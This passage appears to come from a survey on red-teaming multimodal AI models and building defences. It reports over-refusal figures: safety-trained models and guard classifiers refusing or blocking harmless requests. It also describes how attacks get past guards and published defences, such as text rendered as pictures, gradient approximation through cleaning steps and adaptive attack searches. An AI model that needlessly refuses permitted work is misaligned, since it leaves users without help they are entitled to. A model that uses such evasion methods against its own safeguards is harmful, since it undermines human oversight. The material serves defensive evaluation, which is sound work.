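A developer learns more from finding ten different weaknesses than from seeing the same trick work on 1,000 requests. Wang and colleagues measured variety by converting each successful prompt into a vector and averaging the differences between pairs, so 0 means the prompts are practically identical. On GPT-5.2, an attack called Mousetrap succeeded on 97.5% of requests but scored only 0.17 for variety. EvoSynth scored 0.82 and also succeeded almost every time, so testers don't always have to choose between variety and a high success rate.

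These measures can miss variety in pictures. An attack called JOOD scored almost zero for variety in OpenRT. Li and colleagues also found no variety in its fixed text, but scored its pictures at 0.41 on a similar scale, compared with 0.08 for FigStep's. Their comparison of strategies can miss variety in pictures too, because it uses only written descriptions. On one measure in that comparison, TreeTeaming's 15 strategies for GPT-4o scored 2.71 and a collection of 15 published methods scored 2.69. This is weak evidence that the program discovered more varied attacks than people had.

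### What automation leaves to people

People still decide what the programs look for. Chen and colleagues began with expert-guided red teaming, sorted the successful attacks into five patterns and built the agent's first attacks from them. They also chose the laws and reports that define the risks it tests for. An agent that scores replies against a written definition would probably overlook a fault nobody had defined, such as GPT-4o's unexpected imitation of users' voices, which human testers noticed. Wang and colleagues also credit manual testing with finding subtle weaknesses, but give its high cost and limited scale and coverage as the reasons to automate.

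People also have to check the results. Human readers discovered that most of the "successful" translated attacks had produced harmless translations. Domain experts still need to check medical and scientific answers. Programs can reduce the experts' work by grouping similar attacks and selecting varied examples for them to read.

Sound has received less attention than pictures. ARMS, TreeTeaming and OpenRT cannot create spoken attacks, so a voice assistant could pass all their tests without ever being tested on a whisper or in a noisy room. Best-of-N covers speech, but Hughes and colleagues sent recordings directly to the models and judged only the text of GPT-4o's replies, not the voice. They also edited only one kind of input at a time. None of the four tools searches for attacks that combine a picture with speech.

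## How findings become defences

A developer can respond to a fault by retraining the model, adding a check outside it, or both. The developer then has to measure whether the fault is gone and what else has changed. OpenAI did all of this after testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice.

### From an imitated voice to a voice classifier

OpenAI linked some of the imitations to short, often inaudible user messages, such as those the app recorded when someone coughed or spoke hands-free in a noisy car. Spoken conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or malformed.

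In all the spoken examples that OpenAI used for this stage of training, the ideal reply was in the voice that the system had specified, so the model learned to keep to that voice. Because the trained model still occasionally imitated users, OpenAI also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while GPT-4o is speaking and stops the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human voices. The classifier caught every wrong voice (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 to 5 of every 100 conversations it stopped should have continued.

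These figures are not enough to calculate a normal user's chance of being cut off, because that also depends on how common wrong voices were in the test, which OpenAI did not publish. Suppose half of 1,000 English test clips contained a wrong voice. The classifier would have caught all 500 and wrongly flagged 21 of the 500 normal clips, or about 4%, because 500 out of 521 is 96%. If wrong voices then occurred in one real conversation in 1,000, the classifier would correctly stop 100 conversations out of 100,000 and wrongly stop about 4,200. But if OpenAI measured precision on a realistic mix of conversations, the classifier would wrongly stop only about four. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people are not speaking English.

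OpenAI relied on training for two other audio risks. It taught GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, but to still name the source of a famous quotation, whoever reads it aloud. It also taught the model to refuse to guess traits a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, and to answer cautiously about those it might reveal, such as an accent. The table shows the share of correct responses.

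| Test | Early model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Responds correctly to questions about sensitive traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Both scores for identifying speakers rose, so the model had got better at telling the two kinds of request apart and was not just refusing more often. It still failed to comply with about one legitimate request in six. The score for sensitive traits combines requests that should be refused with those that should be answered, so the 16% that the model still got wrong could be harmful guesses, needless refusals or both.

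OpenAI used cruder measures to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs. It built filters that blocked any output containing music, and during the limited trial of the new voice mode it told the model not to sing at all.

### Turning testers' prompts into tests and training data

A developer needs many similar prompts and a rule for scoring the replies to measure a fault that testers have found and later to check a repair. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. Testers had found gaps in the safeguards against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the ones the testers had used. In DALL-E 3, a language model prepares each request before the image generator receives it. A classifier based on GPT-4 therefore checked whether that model had either refused the new prompts or rewritten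 them to comply with the policy.

Anthropic describes a similar progression, in which experts first define a threat and probe the model by hand. As they learn what works, they standardise their inputs, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations. Anthropic also uses one model to generate attacks, trains another on the results, and can repeat the cycle to look for new attacks.

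OpenAI reused testers' recordings to check GPT-4o's safeguards on a range of voices. Recordings in several languages showed that the voice classifier worked better in some than in others. The company also converted existing typed tests into synthetic speech, so it did not have to write new ones. This method does not suit equations or computer code, and a failure may come from the speech software rather than the model.

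Training data must also include the reply the developer wants. If every example ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anything that looks similar, so developers add harmless counterparts. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) paired photographs of groups of people with questions such as "Who is the researcher?" The model could answer only by relying on a stereotype, so it should refuse. In the harmless version, added text says that the person on the left has a doctorate and leads a research project, so the model should point to that person. For some of the harmless examples, the team used the model's own answers, keeping only the correct ones, which helped preserve its existing abilities.

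### Safety training on images and sound

Safety training addresses cases where a model understands a harmful request but has not learned to refuse it in a particular form. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues had found that models often failed in this way when asked to mark a place in a picture, so they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures of examples. The table shows refusal rates in per cent. The last column shows the rates on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

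| Safety examples in training | Harmful, answer in words | Harmful, mark a place | Harmless but suspicious-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Answers in words only | 86.5 | 1.8 | 27.3 |
| Marking places only | 95.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 |
| Both | 92.9 | 96.5 | 24.7 |

Training only on answers in words made the model even less likely to refuse when asked to mark a place. A developer that trains only on the familiar form of a request can therefore make another form less safe. The full mixture solved this problem, and the model still located ordinary objects about as well as before (65.4% of the time, compared with 65.5%). But it refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 15%. It refused less than 4% of harmless requests similar to those in its training data, so a test built from the same material would have missed most of the unnecessary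 refusals.

Other training data can make a model refuse far more harmless requests. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Rong and colleagues in which a reasoning version of the same model refused 21% of the harmless MOSSBench requests before training. It refused 64% after training on a data set called Think-in-Safety and 95% after training on VLGuard. A different model trained on VLGuard had resisted FigStep well, but given these figures, some of that resistance may have been a general reluctance to answer.

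Developers can reduce needless refusals by penalising them during training. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that also learns to ask the user a question when a request is unclear. It refused 19.7% of the harmless MOSSBench requests, down from 24.6% before the training. When trained without the penalty, it refused 33.5%. Another safety-trained model refused 38.4% and also scored lower on a test of safety, at 73.9% compared with 79.6%. The drawback is that users sometimes have to answer a question first.

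GPT-4o's audio scores show that training can improve refusals and legitimate answers at the same time, although the scores cover only two privacy risks. JALMBench compared defences for audio-language models and found that they gave limited protection against jailbreaks.

### Encoders that resist computed noise

Safety training does not necessarily stop a perturbation from changing what the encoder detects. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons may still answer if noise makes a gun look like a toy. Developers can instead use adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right output for altered images. In symbols, they look for parameters *θ* that

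minimise the average of max *ℓ*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*), where the maximum is over all *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is the correct output and *ℓ* measures the model's error. For each image, the inner step searches for the change within the bound *ε* that increases the error most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on that altered image. As the network improves, the inner step has to search for new weaknesses. Training is slow because the computer must attack the model at every step.

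In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and tested them with a strong white-box attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The caption scores below measure how closely the model's descriptions match people's, and are not percentages. The question scores are percentages of correct answers.

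| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE, a version of CLIP with later adversarial training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with large-scale adversarial training on pictures and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the language model too | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

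FARE keeps its vectors close to CLIP's, so a developer can put it into an existing model without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP limits how much resistance FARE can gain. AdvXLCLIP-L doesn't have to match CLIP and did much better under attack, but the developer has to retrain its connection to the language model. Even the most resistant version lost more than a third of its accuracy on questions under attack.

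The loss of accuracy is larger for reading text in pictures than the averages suggest. On a test of that ability with unaltered images, accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. A company that uses a model to read forms might not accept even the 3.9-point loss.

The order of training matters too. When the researchers applied adversarial training to a version of LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its performance under the strong attack was zero. The language model could not make up for an encoder whose output was so easily disturbed.

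The resistant models also produced much less toxic text in response to computed jailbreak images, although nobody had trained them against jailbreaks. But this kind of encoder offers no obvious protection against FigStep, which uses a picture of ordinary, legible words that the encoder is supposed to recognise.

### Cleaning or randomising the input

Another defence, which needs no retraining, alters the input before the model receives it, for example by compressing a recording or adding random noise to a picture. A computed perturbation depends on the combined effect of many small changes, so disturbing them can weaken the attack while leaving the main content intact.

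Malik and colleagues measured this inside LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Before they added noise, the vectors for an attacked picture had a similarity of 0.53 to those for the clean original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding noise raised the similarity to 0.71. It also raised performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the resistant encoders, and hardly changed performance on clean pictures. Warning the model in its instructions that the picture might be altered gave only marginal gains.

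The random noise still helped when the attacker knew about it and computed a perturbation that worked on average across many random versions. It failed against a fully adaptive white-box attack, so Malik and colleagues recommend it only where the attacker does not know what the system does to the picture. Tests of WhisperInject showed that audio compression is also unreliable.

Cleaning an input does little against an attack such as a clearly written instruction, which survives ordinary handling. It can also come too late, for example when a microphone has already turned ultrasound into an audible voice.

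### Classifiers that read the input or the answer

Many systems use a guard, a classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and replaces anything unsafe with a refusal. A company can add one without retraining the main model, but the guard can only check the content it receives.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests first as typed text and then as pictures of the same words. WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked all 100 typed requests and none of the pictures. Llama Guard 3, also text-only, blocked 81 typed requests and none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which also takes pictures, blocked 99 requests in each form. The text-only guards also let through every harmless request sent as a picture, because the pictures never reached them.

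The system as a whole could still look safe because the model refused requests that the guard missed. With a text-only guard in front of it, the open model InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 pictures, and the guard blocked none. With GuardReasoner-VL, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the guard. A company that saw only the totals might think the guards performed similarly, but the difference would matter if it switched to a weaker model. On Pixtral, which answers many such requests, the pictures succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, about as often with either text-only guard, and 2% of the time with GuardReasoner-VL.

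#### What needless blocking costs

A guard that blocks more attacks may also block more harmless requests. WildGuard caught every typed attack, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that it also blocked 78% of harmless requests chosen because they look dangerous and 13% of ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 19% of the attacks but blocked only about 10% of the dangerous-looking requests and about 1% of the ordinary ones.

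*PGuard* (2026) reports that a newer guard for multimodal models wrongly blocked about 6% to 15% of difficult but harmless text requests, depending on the version. For ordinary requests that included other inputs, the average was 0.11% to 0.60%. At 0.11%, the guard would still wrongly block 1,100 of every million such requests.

An attacker can exploit this weakness. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that alters safe inputs so that image guards classify them as unsafe. The attack could stop people from using a service, although it does not produce harmful content.

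#### Guards for speech and combined inputs

Transcript filters miss dangers in the sound itself, so some newer guards take the recording directly as input. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, and taught it to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested three guards of this broad type on 1,928 spoken requests and reported F1 scores from 82% to 90%. The test excluded guards built for text, images or video because they do not accept sound.

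A guard may accept a type of input and still misjudge it. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guards and general models on about 184,000 items. The guards had difficulty with attacks that split the harmful meaning between inputs or disguised it in elaborate prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs with meaningless text, blank pictures, blank videos or silence, guards often still classified them as unsafe. Guards were also oversensitive to wording common in jailbreaks when it was paired with harmless pictures, which suggests that some of their apparent success on jailbreaks comes from recognising familiar phrases.

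### Why many published defences failed

A defence can stop every attack in a test and still fail when an attacker changes method. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Research on image classifiers showed years ago how much difference that knowledge makes.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

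Some of these defences cleaned each picture in a way that interrupted the gradient. But a cleaned picture *g*(*x*) must stay close to the original *x*, or the classifier would not recognise it. The attacker can therefore run the cleaning step as normal and ignore it when computing the gradient of the classifier *f*:

gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ gradient of *f* at *g*(*x*).

This is only an approximation, but over many small steps it produces a working attack. Other defences changed the picture at random, so the gradient differed each time. Attackers averaged the gradient over many random versions of the picture to find a perturbation that worked on most of them.

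The new attacks reduced the accuracy of five of the seven defences to 5% or less. Adversarial training, which did not rely on hiding the gradient, kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small images, which was a real improvement but far from a solution.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a hidden gradient. One sign is that a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has more information. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that their absence is not proof, because the signs do not cover every case.

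#### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from several companies and universities, found the same problem in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose a suitable program that proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The table shows some of the results.

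| Kind of defence | Example | Adaptive attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | More than 95 |
| Training on known prompt injections | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Training on known jailbreaks | Circuit Breakers | 100 |
| Filter on the input | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | More than 90 |
| Filter on the input | PIGuard | 71 |
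| Hidden second run of the model | MELON | 76, or 95 if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. A fixed set tests a defence only against attacks that its designers could already have seen, but a real attacker can write new ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of altered pictures also failed. Adversarial training worked better for classifiers because it computed new attacks throughout training, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it had used.

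People were still better attackers than programs. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected group of defences and tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This is a reason to include skilled people in the final test of a defence, even if programs do most of the earlier testing.

Other users might find these defences harder to break than the researchers did. They allowed their attacks a lot of computation, and in the tests of filters the attacking program could see the filter's confidence score, which a customer might not. The researchers still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

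All 12 defences were for text, but adaptive attacks also work with images. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) describes a program that improves both its strategy and its parameters as it attacks. It succeeded on 79% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 82% of those to Seed 2.0, and it still worked against a selection of defences. The best detector for AudioHijack also found fewer attacks once the attacker adapted to it.

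#### Tests that give the defence too much information

An evaluation can also overstate how well a defence works. Zhang and colleagues sent two models harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic. The guard model WildGuard blocked 28–30% of them when it read the disguised text, as it would in real use, but 98% when it read the original requests. The researchers found that published software for such tests often has no way to store the two versions separately, so a test could give the guard the original by mistake.

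The same mistake affected a defence called ECSO, which rechecks an answer using a written description of the picture. In the most extreme case, it seemed to reduce attack success by 63 percentage points. When ECSO received only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was three points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Two filters that miss the same attacks

Developers often combine defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a company has two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

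*P*(both miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A has missed).

Out of 1,000 attacks, filter A misses 100. If the filters' errors are independent, filter B misses 10% of those 100, so ten attacks get through, or 1% of the total. But the attacks that A misses may be unusually hard to detect. If B misses half of them, 50 get through, or 5%. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through.

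Two text-only guards can miss the same attacks. If both catch every typed attack but miss every picture, then in a test of 900 typed attacks and 100 pictures, each guard misses 10%. Together they also miss 10%, because they miss the same 100 pictures. An attacker who discovers this will send only pictures, and the combined miss rate will rise to 100%. Even if two guards' misses are independent in a fixed test, that gives little assurance, because an adaptive attacker looks for whatever gets past both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guards combined.

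A company should therefore test its filters together and choose ones that work in different ways, such as one that checks images and another that checks the final answer. It also has to count the extra false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests and these errors are independent, the two together block 9.75%.

### Retesting each version

A repair can stop working when a developer retrains the model, replaces the encoder or changes how an application shrinks pictures. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings can also go out of date as a product changes. Developers can keep successful attacks as regression tests and run them on every new version to check that old faults have not returned. Each test should include the original picture or recording, the surrounding conversation and the response the developer wants.

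Developers should keep some attacks out of the training data for testing, because a good score on attacks used in training may mean only that the model has learned those examples. The choice of test attacks can greatly affect the score. After Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, it refused to mark a place for 96.5% of new requests from a collection used in training. It refused 92.8% of requests from a separate collection on a subject covered in training, but only 68.9% on a subject that training had left out. Within that new subject, it refused 97.2% of requests that would harm people and 59.0% of those that would harm the robot receiving the instructions. Testing only on randomly chosen examples from the training collection would not have revealed the drop, or that requests harming the robot were its main cause.

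It is therefore safer to hold back whole kinds of attack from training, as well as individual examples. Training on attacks from ARMS, for example, stopped an older attack on one test set but not ARMS itself. Held-back tests also lose value if a team repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes, because the model may come to fit those tests even though they were never in its training data. The team then needs to add new ones.

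A regression test for GPT-4o's voice imitation could include the coughs, noisy recordings and cut-off messages that preceded the fault, with some languages and kinds of noise held back from training. For each new version, testers would count how many imitated voices and how many normal conversations the classifier stopped. People and programs would also look for new ways to cause the fault, and testers would add any that worked to the tests for the next version.
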